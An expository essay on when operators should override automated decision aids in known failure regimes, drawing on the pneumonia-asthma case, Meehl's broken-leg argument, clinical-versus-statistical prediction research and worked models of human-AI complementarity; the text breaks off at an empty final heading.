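# Overriding automated decision aids in known failure regimes, and whether operators can recognise those regimes

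## Why a better-than-human aid may still need overriding

A decision aid is a system that recommends a decision, diagnosis, forecast or action, which a person may accept or reject. Examples include hospital risk scores and the formulas parole boards use to estimate who will reoffend. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and makes the final decision, such as a clinician, air traffic controller or caseworker. An aid can be more accurate than its operators on average and still go badly wrong in one kind of case, and sometimes people know in advance which kind. In principle, an operator who overrides the aid only in those cases can do better than either the aid alone or a person working without it. In practice, the operator has to recognise those cases before making the decision, and has to follow the aid in all others.

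*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC measures how well a model ranks the patients who die above those who survive; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A simpler program that learned readable rules found that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Outside hospital their risk is much higher than average, so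 a model with this rule would recommend sending home people who urgently need hospital care.

Suppose a hospital gave such a model to its emergency physicians. For most patients, a physician would do well to follow it. When the chart lists asthma, though, a low risk score means little, and the physician should admit the patient anyway. Pneumonia with asthma is a *failure regime*, a describable class of cases in which people know the aid is much less accurate than usual. The asthma entry on the chart is a *regime cue*, anything the operator can observe that indicates a case is in a failure regime. An *override* is any decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. *Selective override* is the policy of following the aid except in cases the operator judges to be in a failure regime.

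The hospital in this story is imaginary. The researchers thought the neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. The AUC figures compare models with one another, not with doctors. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma error, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they could not look inside it for similar errors. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care and so appear safe. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but there they could correct it by changing a single weight.

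If the makers of an aid can repair a known failure, they should, and the operator then has nothing to override. Selective override is for known failures that nobody has repaired, perhaps because the hospital bought the aid as a finished product or because the data needed for a repair do not exist. Such data are often missing in medicine because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect cleaner records.

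### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. As Grove and Meehl retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the equation gives Professor X a .84 probability of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a femur a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, so nobody would still accept the .84 estimate.

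Meehl took the problem seriously. People who build formulas leave out facts of this kind because each one is rare. But there are many such facts, and together they may make the formula wrong for a sizeable group of people.

The story is persuasive because a hip cast is unusual evidence. Anyone can recognise one with almost no chance of error, and everyone knows that a person wearing one is unlikely to go out that evening. Grove and Meehl point out that exceptions in ordinary prediction tend to have neither advantage. A parole board member who believes that a prisoner's new marriage will keep him out of trouble may be wrong both about the marriage and about how marriage affects reoffending.

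A broken-leg case, in Meehl's sense, is a case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula omits. The asthma example is a little different, since the pneumonia models did include asthma but gave it the wrong sign. The timing also differs, because the sociologist hears about the leg by luck that week, whereas a physician could learn about the asthma problem before seeing any patients. Advance notice is valuable because someone can check that class of cases against past records before anyone acts on the warning.

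### The record that an override has to beat

Anyone who wants to override a formula has to account for decades of evidence that formulas predict at least as well as people do. According to Aegisdottir (2006), the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinician in 19 of the 20 comparisons in Meehl's book. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a draw because its test statistics were too high.

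For the 1996 paper, Grove gathered 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, in which people and a mechanical procedure had predicted the same health outcomes or human behaviour. The procedures ranged from a cut-off on a single variable to early artificial intelligence, and the people ranged from untrained judges to medical subspecialists. Grove counted one side as more accurate only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, the procedure was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and people were more accurate in 8.

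In most of the studies, the clinicians also saw all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more information than they did. In one early comparison that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Across the 136 studies, experience and years of training made little or no difference to how accurate clinicians were compared with the formula.

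Grove had hoped to find the areas in which clinicians do better, but the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common. He and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information. Extra information may also explain the medical exceptions that Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) discuss in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. In one, a critical care physician predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness, but the physician had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than this kind of judgement did.

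Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that researchers ran these comparisons on single, discrete decisions in the laboratory, not in clinical practice. The objection has some force for medicine, since a physician can see a patient again and reconsider. But it does not apply to all the evidence. Dawes and colleagues describe a follow-up of prisoners whom Pennsylvania's parole board released after interviews in 1977 and 1978. These were real decisions, and the interviewers had also read the prisoners' files. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail on parole within a year; the largest correlation was .06. A model using three facts about offences and prison conduct also predicted poorly, but did better than the interviewers, with a correlation of .22.

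### Room for a narrow exception

Grove and Meehl infer from this record that clinicians tend to be wrong when they go against a formula. On yes-or-no predictions, the clinician and the formula are right equally often in the cases where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in more than half of those disagreements, they would beat the formula overall, and in general they do not. A general licence to override would let operators act on those disagreements, which on average would make their decisions worse. In the few experiments that Dawes and colleagues could find on this point, people who saw a model's output and could "improve" on it also did worse than the model alone.

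However, the disagreements may not all be of one kind. Suppose that a clinician and a formula disagree about 200 patients in 1,000, and that the clinician is right about 90 of them and the formula about 110. The clinician finishes 20 correct predictions behind. Grove and Meehl suspect that most such disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the same facts as the formula, but less well and less consistently from one patient to the next. So suppose that only 20 of the 200 are deliberate exceptions, like the broken leg, and that the clinician is right in 15 of them. In the other 180, the clinician is right 75 times and the formula 105. The formula's lead of 30 in the 180 outweighs the clinician's lead of 10 in the 20. But a clinician who followed the formula in the 180 and overrode it only in the 20 would finish 10 correct predictions ahead of it.

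The numbers are invented, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had measured the real ones. Their own review could not supply them because Grove gave each study a single overall result, which would hide a class of patients on whom the formula failed if it did better overall. The record therefore leaves room for allowing overrides in narrow, described exceptions, but it doesn't show that any particular exception is justified. That depends on how often operators recognise the regime when it is present and how often they think they see it when it is absent. Grove and Meehl also noted that if clinicians' deliberate exceptions are their good ones, persuading them to stop making exceptions could make their judgements worse, because they would still weight the evidence carelessly in all the other cases.

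Meehl and Grove wanted clinicians to learn that in general they do worse than the equation, that a clear-cut broken leg lets them improve on it "once in a while", and that they should set a high threshold for going against it. A high threshold makes sense because clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", according to a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, as quoted on CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers.

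### Three reasons for going against the aid

Three physicians might each admit a pneumonia patient whom the aid has scored as low risk, but for different reasons. The first has read "asthma" on the chart. The second has found nothing like that but thinks the patient looks worse than the score suggests. The third accepts the score but admits the patient because he lives alone and is frightened. The hospital's records would show three overrides, but only the first physician has made a selective override.

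Her reason applies to a whole class of patients, so other people can test it. They can look up how asthmatic patients with low scores have fared, and another physician with the same chart should reach the same decision. She can still be wrong if the chart is out of date or the makers have fixed the aid since she heard about the problem.

The physician with the bad feeling may well be right, because seeing the patient gives him information that the aid lacks, much like the critical care physician who outdid APACHE-II. But nobody can know how often such feelings are right until someone keeps count, and a striking detail about one person is a poor guide until one knows how many other people share it. Dawes and colleagues describe a case at the University of Oregon, where the psychology faculty had decided to use a formula to reject the weakest applicants for graduate study. Dawes told his colleagues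 on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed, but he secretly included some who had failed but had particular strengths that grades and test scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of a place. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

Dawes and colleagues would have the physician record his impression rather than ignore it, so that someone can add it to the model as a variable and test whether it improves the predictions. If low-scoring patients who "look worse" do turn out to die more often, the impression can become part of the aid, or other physicians can learn that such patients are a failure regime for it.

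The aid may have made no mistake about the frightened patient. The physician agrees with it about the risk but disagrees about what to do, which depends on how much weight to give the patient's wishes, a free bed, or a small chance of death at home. She still needs the prediction. Grove and Meehl insist that every choice of intervention rests on a forecast of its effects, even for clinicians who say they want to change outcomes and not merely predict them. Her override can't be judged right or wrong by whether the patient survives. If a hospital finds many such overrides, it has reason to reconsider the level of risk at which it admits people, but no particular reason to doubt the aid. However, a physician who wants a different outcome can easily talk herself into believing that the case is special.

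### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Operators can err in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself, as when a physician sees a low risk score and sends an asthmatic patient home without reading the chart. Silence counts because some aids only raise alarms, and a physician who takes the lack of an alarm as proof that all is well has skipped the same check. *Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than they are, as when a physician admits patient after patient whom the aid has correctly scored as low risk.

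The same person can override sound scores and accept faulty ones in a single shift, and counting overrides is not enough to detect this. Suppose the aid fails on patients with asthma, who make up one patient in twenty. A physician who overrides one score in twenty may have overridden the scores of every patient with asthma or of none.

Behavioral Scientist's essay *Don't Touch the Computer* summarises an experiment on algorithm aversion by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants predicted how well MBA students would do, using undergraduate scores, interview ratings and work experience. In a practice round they saw an algorithm's answers, which were generally far better than their own. They could then use the algorithm for the predictions that earned them money, but they mostly chose not to and earned less as a result. The experimenters suggested that participants dwelt far more on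 the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes than on their own, more regular ones.

If that explanation is right, it is a problem for selective override, because a known failure regime is a set of mistakes that look stupid. Physicians know that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. A physician who hears that the aid scores patients as though asthma were protective may get better at catching its errors on asthmatic patients, but may also stop trusting its scores for everyone else.

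## When selective override beats following the aid

A physician who overrides an aid only on patients with asthma will reject some good advice along with the bad, because charts contain mistakes and people misread them. Whether she does better than she would by always following the aid depends on a few quantities. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) was an early attempt to work them out, intended for the expert systems and decision support programs of the 1980s.

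In their opening example, an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but she can't tell the good ones from the bad. When she rejects one, she has to solve the problem in whatever time is left, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, her overall accuracy is

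P(correct) = P(advice correct | accept) × P(accept) + P(user correct | reject) × P(reject)
= 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The operator does worse with the aid than without it, although the aid is more accurate than she is. Her accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice she accepts, from 40% if she rejects everything to 70% if she accepts everything. She would have to accept two-thirds of the advice to match the 60% she manages alone.

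The obvious objection is that people accept good advice more often than bad. Lehner and colleagues thought that nobody should assume this without strong reasons, because it would mean that the weaker problem solver could outperform the stronger one before doing any work on the problem. Their reply is fair if the user can rely only on her general competence. It is less convincing when she knows in advance of a class of cases where the aid fails, since finding the word "asthma" on a chart takes much less skill than predicting who will die of pneumonia.

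### Users who can tell good advice from bad

Suppose the user does have some ability to discriminate, and accepts 70% of correct advice but only 30% of wrong advice. The equation now needs three terms:

Selective override can be less accurate than always following the aid, even when users reject wrong advice more often than correct advice. If the aid is correct 70% of the time, and users accept 70% of its correct advice, reject 70% of its wrong advice, and are right 40% of the time after rejecting advice, they will be correct about 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.66). Always following the aid would make them correct 70% of the time.

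This beats the user's own 60% but is below the 70% she would get by accepting all of the aid's advice. Lehner and colleagues could make the pair outperform both the user and the aid by assuming a less accurate aid and a user who is better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice. If the aid is right 55% of the time and the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice, the pair scores 68%.

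They also considered a user who is a good judge of her own limits but knows nothing about the aid's. Before starting, she predicts whether she would solve the problem correctly on her own, and 70% of the time her prediction is right. If she expects to succeed she ignores the aid, and otherwise she accepts its advice. With "user correct" meaning that she would be correct without the aid,

Suppose a user's own judgement is correct 60% of the time, and the aid's advice is correct 70% of the time whether or not the user's judgement is correct. The user ignores the aid in 70% of the cases where their own judgement is correct and uses it in 70% of the cases where their judgement is wrong. Their probability of a correct final decision is then (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.742, compared with 0.7 if they always followed the aid. The three terms cover ignoring the aid when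 the user is correct, using correct advice when the user is also correct, and using correct advice when the user is wrong.

This user beats the aid, but the example assumes that she chooses instantly and so keeps her full 60% accuracy when she works alone. If the user who judges the aid's advice keeps her 60% too, she also scores 0.742, so the example doesn't show that knowing oneself is worth more than knowing the aid. With independent errors, user and aid are both right in 42% of cases and both wrong in 12%, and only one of them is right in the remaining 46%. Anyone who picks the right one in 70% of those remaining cases scores 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.46, whether they judge themselves or the aid. To beat the aid's 70%, they have to pick correctly in more than 61% of those cases.

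### Shared errors

People and aids often draw on the same knowledge, so they may also fail on the same problems. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which the user is right only on problems that the aid also gets right. They reported that the pair's accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.67. They said the effect of such dependence was usually small and left it out of the rest of their analysis.

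This comparison has two mistakes. First, the 0.68 comes from the example with the 55% aid, while the intended starting example gives 0.66. With that corrected, sharing errors with the aid appears to help slightly, which makes no sense. The second mistake explains this result: the two cases involve different users. In the 0.66 case, the user is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice. In the 0.67 case, the user can solve 60% of all problems, all of them among the 70% that the aid gets right.

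A fair comparison would keep the user's accuracy the same in both cases, which the paper does not do. With the user at 60%, the paper's equation gives the pair an accuracy of 74% when the errors are independent and 67% when they are shared, which is below the aid's 70%. With the user at 40%, the pair's accuracy falls from 66% to 61%. If the errors are shared completely, the pair cannot exceed 70%, however well the user can tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, because each rejection either leaves a wrong answer wrong or risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

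Some evidence suggests that people and machines share errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a procedure in which an independent second person breaks the tie when a human and an AI disagree. Averaged over ten datasets, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the cases where that answer was wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompts such as an instruction to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

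An operator gains little from knowing that the aid is bad at some class of cases unless she is better at them. Both may misread a blurred scan, for example. Overriding is more promising for the asthma error, because it came from a quirk in the records and a physician has no reason to make the same mistake.

### The gain from a known regime

The equations above treat all problems alike, but a known failure regime divides them into two classes. The table gives a symbol and an invented example value for each relevant quantity.

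| | Inside the regime | Outside the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | p = 0.05 | 1 − p = 0.95 |
| Accuracy of the aid | a1 = 0.40 | a0 = 0.92 |
| Accuracy of the operator deciding alone | u1 = 0.70 | u0 = 0.80 |
| Chance that the operator sets the aid aside | h = 0.80 | f |

Here h is the hit rate, the share of cases inside the regime that the operator recognises, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of cases outside it that she wrongly takes to be inside. When she flags a case, she ignores the recommendation and decides for herself, though she sometimes reaches the same answer.

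An operator who always follows the aid is right in a share p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0 of cases. With selective override, her accuracy inside the regime becomes h·u1 + (1 − h)·a1, and outside it f·u0 + (1 − f)·a0. Weighting these by p and 1 − p and subtracting the accuracy of always following leaves

gain = p·h·(u1 − a1) − (1 − p)·f·(a0 − u0).

The first term is what she wins on the cases she correctly flags, and the second is what she loses on false alarms.

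In 10,000 cases, the aid alone gets 8,940 right (89.4%) and the operator alone gets 7,950. The failure regime covers 500 of these cases, and the operator recognises 400 of them. She gets 280 of those 400 right, where the aid would have got 160, a gain of 120. If her false-alarm rate is 5%, she also overrides the aid in 475 ordinary cases and loses 57 correct decisions, so the pair gets 9,003 right (90.0%). If her false-alarm rate is 15% and she still recognises 400 of the regime cases, she overrides the aid in 1,425 ordinary cases and loses 171 correct decisions. The pair then gets 88.9% right, which is worse than the aid alone.

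The gain is positive when

h/f > (1 − p)(a0 − u0) / [p(u1 − a1)],

which in this example is 0.114/0.015, or 7.6. She must therefore be at least 7.6 times as likely to flag a case inside the regime as one outside it. With a hit rate of 80% she can afford a false-alarm rate of up to 10.5%, and even a perfect hit rate would raise that limit only to 13.2%. The requirement is strict mainly because the regime is rare. If it covered 20% of cases, with the same accuracies inside and outside, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough.

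The same condition applies to a single case. Let q be the chance that the case is in the regime, given what the operator has noticed. Overriding the aid is the better choice if q(u1 − a1) > (1 − q)(a0 − u0), which here requires q to exceed 0.12/0.42, or 29%. Because q starts at 5%, a faint suspicion isn't enough. If the operator's false-alarm rate is 5%, 46% of the cases she flags are in the regime, but at 15% only 22% are.

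Overriding the aid improves the operator's decisions even when only 46% of her flags are correct, because each correct flag raises the chance of a right decision by 30 percentage points and each false alarm lowers it by only 12. If she were much worse than the aid on ordinary cases, false alarms would do more harm, and a larger share of her flags would have to be correct for overriding to help.

The possible gain in overall accuracy is also small. An operator who recognised every case in the regime, with no false alarms, would add 150 correct decisions in 10,000 and bring accuracy to 90.9%. Patients in the regime benefit much more. With a hit rate of 80%, decisions about them are right 64% of the time instead of 40%.

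### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the cases an operator flags are typical of their class, that all errors are equally serious, and that checking takes no time or effort, but each of these assumptions can be false.

False alarms are unlikely to be a random sample of ordinary cases, because operators will more often mistake an ordinary case for one in the regime when it is unusual. The aid may also be weaker on unusual cases. If it is right on only 84% of the false alarms instead of 92%, while the operator still gets 80%, each false alarm lowers expected accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 12. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the pair then gains 63 correct decisions in 10,000 instead of losing 51. But if the operator notices the regime mostly in glaring cases, and the aid is right on 55% of those, nearly all of the gain disappears at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The formula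 still holds if its accuracies come from the cases operators flag, so someone has to record what the aid and the operator each concluded in those cases and how they turned out.

Whether to override an aid can depend on whether one kind of error is worse than another. Suppose an aid has scored 10,000 pneumonia patients as low risk, and an override means admitting the patient anyway. Of these patients, 5% have asthma on their charts. Among those with asthma, 30% need hospital care, compared with 2% of the others. If all errors count equally, a physician shouldn't override even when she is certain about the asthma, because 70% of those admissions would be unnecessary.

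Now suppose that sending home a patient who needs care is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. She should then admit anyone whose chance of needing care is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%. This is the standard threshold for a decision with two kinds of error, which *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) writes as c_I/(c_I + c_II), where c_I and c_II are the weights on the two errors. Patients with asthma are far above the threshold and the others are below it. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, she admits 400 patients with asthma, of whom 120 need it, and 950 others, of whom 19 need it. She prevents 139 dangerous discharges, which together are as bad as 2,780 unnecessary admissions, and makes 1,211 unnecessary admissions.

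Her overrides have, however, made the hospital's decisions almost 11 percentage points less accurate by the ordinary measure. An auditor who counted how many of them were "right" would tell her to stop. The ratio h/f now has to exceed only about 2.1. If unnecessary treatment were the more harmful error, as it might be with risky surgery, the threshold would move the other way and she would need stronger evidence before overriding in favour of treatment. Comparing harms justifies selective override only up to a point. If more than 4.8% of the patients without asthma needed hospital care, the hospital should admit everybody with a low score, which would mean it had set the aid's cut-off in the wrong place.

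Checking takes time and effort, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) include in their model in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*. A correct decision scores 1, a mistake subtracts β, and solving the problem oneself subtracts λ. A person who is right with probability a scores a − (1 − a)β − λ on average by solving the problem, and c − (1 − c)β by accepting a recommendation that is right with probability c. The person should therefore accept whenever c is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75, so even somebody who never makes a mistake should accept advice that is right three times in four. In the five-percent regime above, where the aid is right 40% of the time and the operator 70%, deciding alone is still worthwhile if β = 1 and λ is below 0.6.

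This rule doesn't help operators recognise the failure regime, because it assumes that the aid's stated confidence accurately reflects how often it is right. The pneumonia models would have given a patient with asthma a reassuringly low risk, and an operator couldn't have detected the problem from that number.

The operator also has to look for the cue in every case, including the 95% where there is nothing to find. If looking takes one minute, 10,000 cases take 167 hours, or about two hours and forty minutes for each of the 63 correct decisions gained. Checking a line on a chart that she reads anyway takes no extra time, but a cue that requires a phone call may take more time than the gain justifies.

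The benefit of selective override also depends on when the operator notices the cue. Lehner and colleagues assumed that users lose 20 percentage points of accuracy if they first deliberate over the advice and then have to start again. With the same loss, the operator in the example would be right 50% of the time inside the regime and 60% outside it. The ratio h/f would then have to exceed 61 instead of 7.6, so with a hit rate of 80% her false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 1.3%. If the loss is anywhere near this large, she does far better to notice the cue before she starts weighing the recommendation.

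### When a pair can beat both its members

Since 2020, researchers have studied the same problem under the name *complementarity*, meaning that a human and an algorithm together do better than either alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) offers the framework closest to the gain formula. It divides cases into any number of regimes, each with its own error rates for the human and the algorithm, and gives the human a weight between 0 and 1 in each regime. When the algorithm is better on average, the pair achieves complementarity if and only if the human's weight is concentrated enough on the regimes where the algorithm does worse than the human. With two regimes and weights of h and f, this condition reduces to a positive gain.

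In one example, a physician grading the severity of a disease is off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. The physician is better on one kind of patient and the algorithm on another, and the two kinds are equally common. The pair's combined grade gives the physician's judgment a weight of 0.75 where she is better and 0.25 where the algorithm is better, a ratio of 3. In the first version, the physician's advantage on her better kind is 0.15 grades and the algorithm's advantage on the other is 0.65. The ratio would have to exceed 4.3 for the pair to beat the algorithm, so the pair does slightly worse, with an average error of 0.53. In the second version, the average errors of the physician and the algorithm are unchanged, but their advantages are 0.45 and 0.95. The ratio now only has to exceed 2.1, and the pair's error falls to 0.45. The pair improves because the physician's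 and the algorithm's strengths differ more, although the physician is no more accurate on average and no better at knowing when to trust herself.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that a human and an aid together cannot outperform both the human alone and the aid alone if one is at least as good as the other in every regime, as when their errors are fully shared. The same is true if the human's judgment has the same weight in every regime, as it did for the user who accepted half the advice at random. Complementarity is still possible when both do worse in the same regime, as long as the gap between them there is sufficiently different from the gap elsewhere.

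Operators who don't know when an aid fails cannot safely rely on whichever of them is more confident, the operator or the aid. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even if both are *calibrated*, meaning that among the cases to which either gives a probability of 95%, 95% turn out positive.

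For example, suppose a physician is 95% sure of her answer in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950. The aid disagrees with her in 60 cases, including 40 of the 50 she got wrong, so she is right in only 20 of the 60. Her confidence was calibrated across all 1,000 cases but much too high in the disagreements, where it would have led her to override the aid.

The theorem has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated person gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, nothing the other side predicts can make her wrong, so one side can safely correct the other's obvious errors. Meehl's hip cast is about as close to certainty as evidence gets. A regime cue usually falls short of it, but selective override can also avoid the theorem by using more than the two probabilities, since the theorem covers only rules that use nothing else. Peng and colleagues argue that guarantees need either independent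 predictions or data on how both sides' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. Records of how the aid and its operators have each performed on patients with asthma are such data.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, start from Meehl's broken-leg example and look at individual decisions instead of regimes. They consider yes-or-no questions and assume that when the human and the aid agree, their answer stands. If the aid is more accurate than the human, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the human's overrides correct a wrong recommendation.

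The 50% figure is consistent with the 29% threshold because it applies only to decisions the operator changed, whereas the 29% is the chance that a case lies in the regime. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, she flags 875 cases. If her errors and the aid's are independent within each class, she disagrees with the aid on about 334 of them, and 59% of those changes are corrections.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an aid's answer and then decided. In three studies, clinicians using the aid were more accurate than either the clinicians or the aid alone, and in none of those was the aid more accurate than the clinicians. In the other four, the aid was more accurate, and only 39% to 49% of overrides were corrections. The counts from those four studies suggest that clinicians resisted the aid readily but not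 selectively enough, rather than falling into what the paper calls a "dominance trap", in which a strong aid discourages people from correcting it. Clinicians kept about 85% to 91% of their initially correct answers when the aid was wrong, but they also kept 59% to 84% of their initially wrong answers when the aid was right.

All these conditions assume that somebody knows how good the aid is. Byun and Wilder ask when a person who is unsure of this can still be certain of gaining from it. They set a lower bar than complementarity, since the pair has to beat only the human alone. With normally distributed errors, the person can guarantee a gain if and only if

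γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ)/Var(φ_H).

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the aid's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the aid's errors and her own. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own predictions, φ_H, that is noise rather than a response to the truth, θ. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to offset each other, any positive δ is enough. If 40% of the variation in her predictions is noise and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.2. The more her errors might overlap with the aid's, the better the aid must be, or the noisier her own predictions must be, before using it is safe. Measuring the aid's accuracy in a particular regime removes some of this uncertainty, at least for cases in that regime.

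People can also misuse an aid even when they know how good it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the aid's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts they have already considered. A physician who is worried by a blood test, and then more worried by a score calculated from the same test, has counted it twice. If the overlap is small, the person and the aid together can still do better than either alone. With a moderate overlap, a weak aid makes people worse than they were alone, and with a large overlap the pair is never the best choice. Selective override avoids some of this double counting because the operator uses either the aid's answer or her own instead of blending the two.

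In all of their patterns, the aid alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The gain formula implies the same. If the makers raise the aid's accuracy inside the regime from 40% to 60%, the benefit of each correct flag falls from 30 points to 10, and the required ratio rises from 7.6 to 22.8. An operator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a ratio of 16, so her overrides would have helped before the improvement but would do harm after it.

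Donahue and colleagues prove that if a human and an aid together beat either alone, there must be at least one regime in which they do no better than the unaided human. With selective override, that is the failure regime. In the example, patients inside it get the right decision 64% of the time, down from 70% with an unaided operator, because the operator fails to recognise one in five of them as failure cases and follows the aid's bad advice. Patients outside it go from 80% to 91%. If the regime coincides with a disability or an ethnic group, the hospital raises its overall accuracy while giving that group worse decisions than before.

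## Which failure regimes an operator can see

Selective override helps only if the operator recognises enough of the cases in the failure regime, which depends on what information she has. Asthma is easy to recognise because it is on the patient's chart. She can recognise other regimes only if she checks for them, and some become apparent only after the patient has gone home. The table sorts the regimes by why the aid fails.

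| Why the aid fails | Example | When the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact never reaches it | Muscle wasting, which a standard kidney estimate leaves out | Before the decision, if she sees the patient |
| An input is wrong or missing | An oxygen reading that is too high | Usually only on checking against a second measurement |
| The patient or setting is unlike the training data | An X-ray model in a new hospital | Before the decision, if she knows what the training data contained |
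| Practice has changed since training | A new treatment that lowers the risk of dying | Afterwards, from many outcomes, unless someone warns her |
| Its objective does not fit the case | A survival score for a patient who mainly wants relief from pain | Before the decision or on asking the patient |
| Its errors follow no pattern that a person can state | A misread scan that looks like any other | Afterwards, if at all |

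### Causes and cues

An operator has the best chance of recognising a failure when the aid lacks a relevant fact, because she may know that fact before she reads the recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes his medicines, which the electronic record may omit. Extra information alone did little to help the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review, who usually had more of it than the formula. It is more likely to help if someone has worked out beforehand which missing fact matters and how it should change the recommendation.

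Wrong inputs are harder to notice because the output still looks normal. Anyone who opens the data will spot a weight of 7 kg recorded for a grown man, but not a weight of 70 kg copied from another patient's file. If the software fills gaps with typical values, the operator may not know that a test result is missing.

An operator may know that she is in an unfamiliar setting and still be unable to use that knowledge to decide which outputs to override. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a model that identified high-risk patients from their X-rays very well at Mount Sinai hospital but performed far worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients. A radiologist at another hospital knows that she is not at Mount Sinai, but this is true for every patient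 she sees, so it gives her no basis for overriding the model in some cases and not others. The hospital should stop using the model.

A physician at the bedside may not be able to see that a change in practice has made an aid's predictions wrong. With a new treatment, the same age, blood pressure and test results that once meant a high risk of death now mean a lower one, and only someone who compares predictions with outcomes over some months will find out. That person can then warn everyone else, and physicians who see the new treatment on a later patient's chart can take it into account before deciding. Many of the failure regimes that operators know in advance were probably first discovered after the aid had already made errors.

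The asthma error is a case of mismatched objectives, since the models predicted which patients would die under the care they actually received, while the hospital needed to know which would die if sent home. Amann and colleagues describe a different mismatch, in which the aid is designed to maximise survival but the patient cares more about reducing suffering. As with the frightened patient who lived alone, the forecast may be accurate and only the recommendation wrong. The physician will find this preference on the chart only if someone has asked the patient and recorded the answer.

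Every aid also makes errors that follow no pattern. Amann and colleagues call these random errors and expect them to go unnoticed whenever the physician agrees with the aid. People may sense that an answer is wrong without being able to identify the kind of error, but the evidence is not encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode 39% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. Even if every override of a wrong answer had produced a right one, they would have been correct on about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

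### Learning an error boundary

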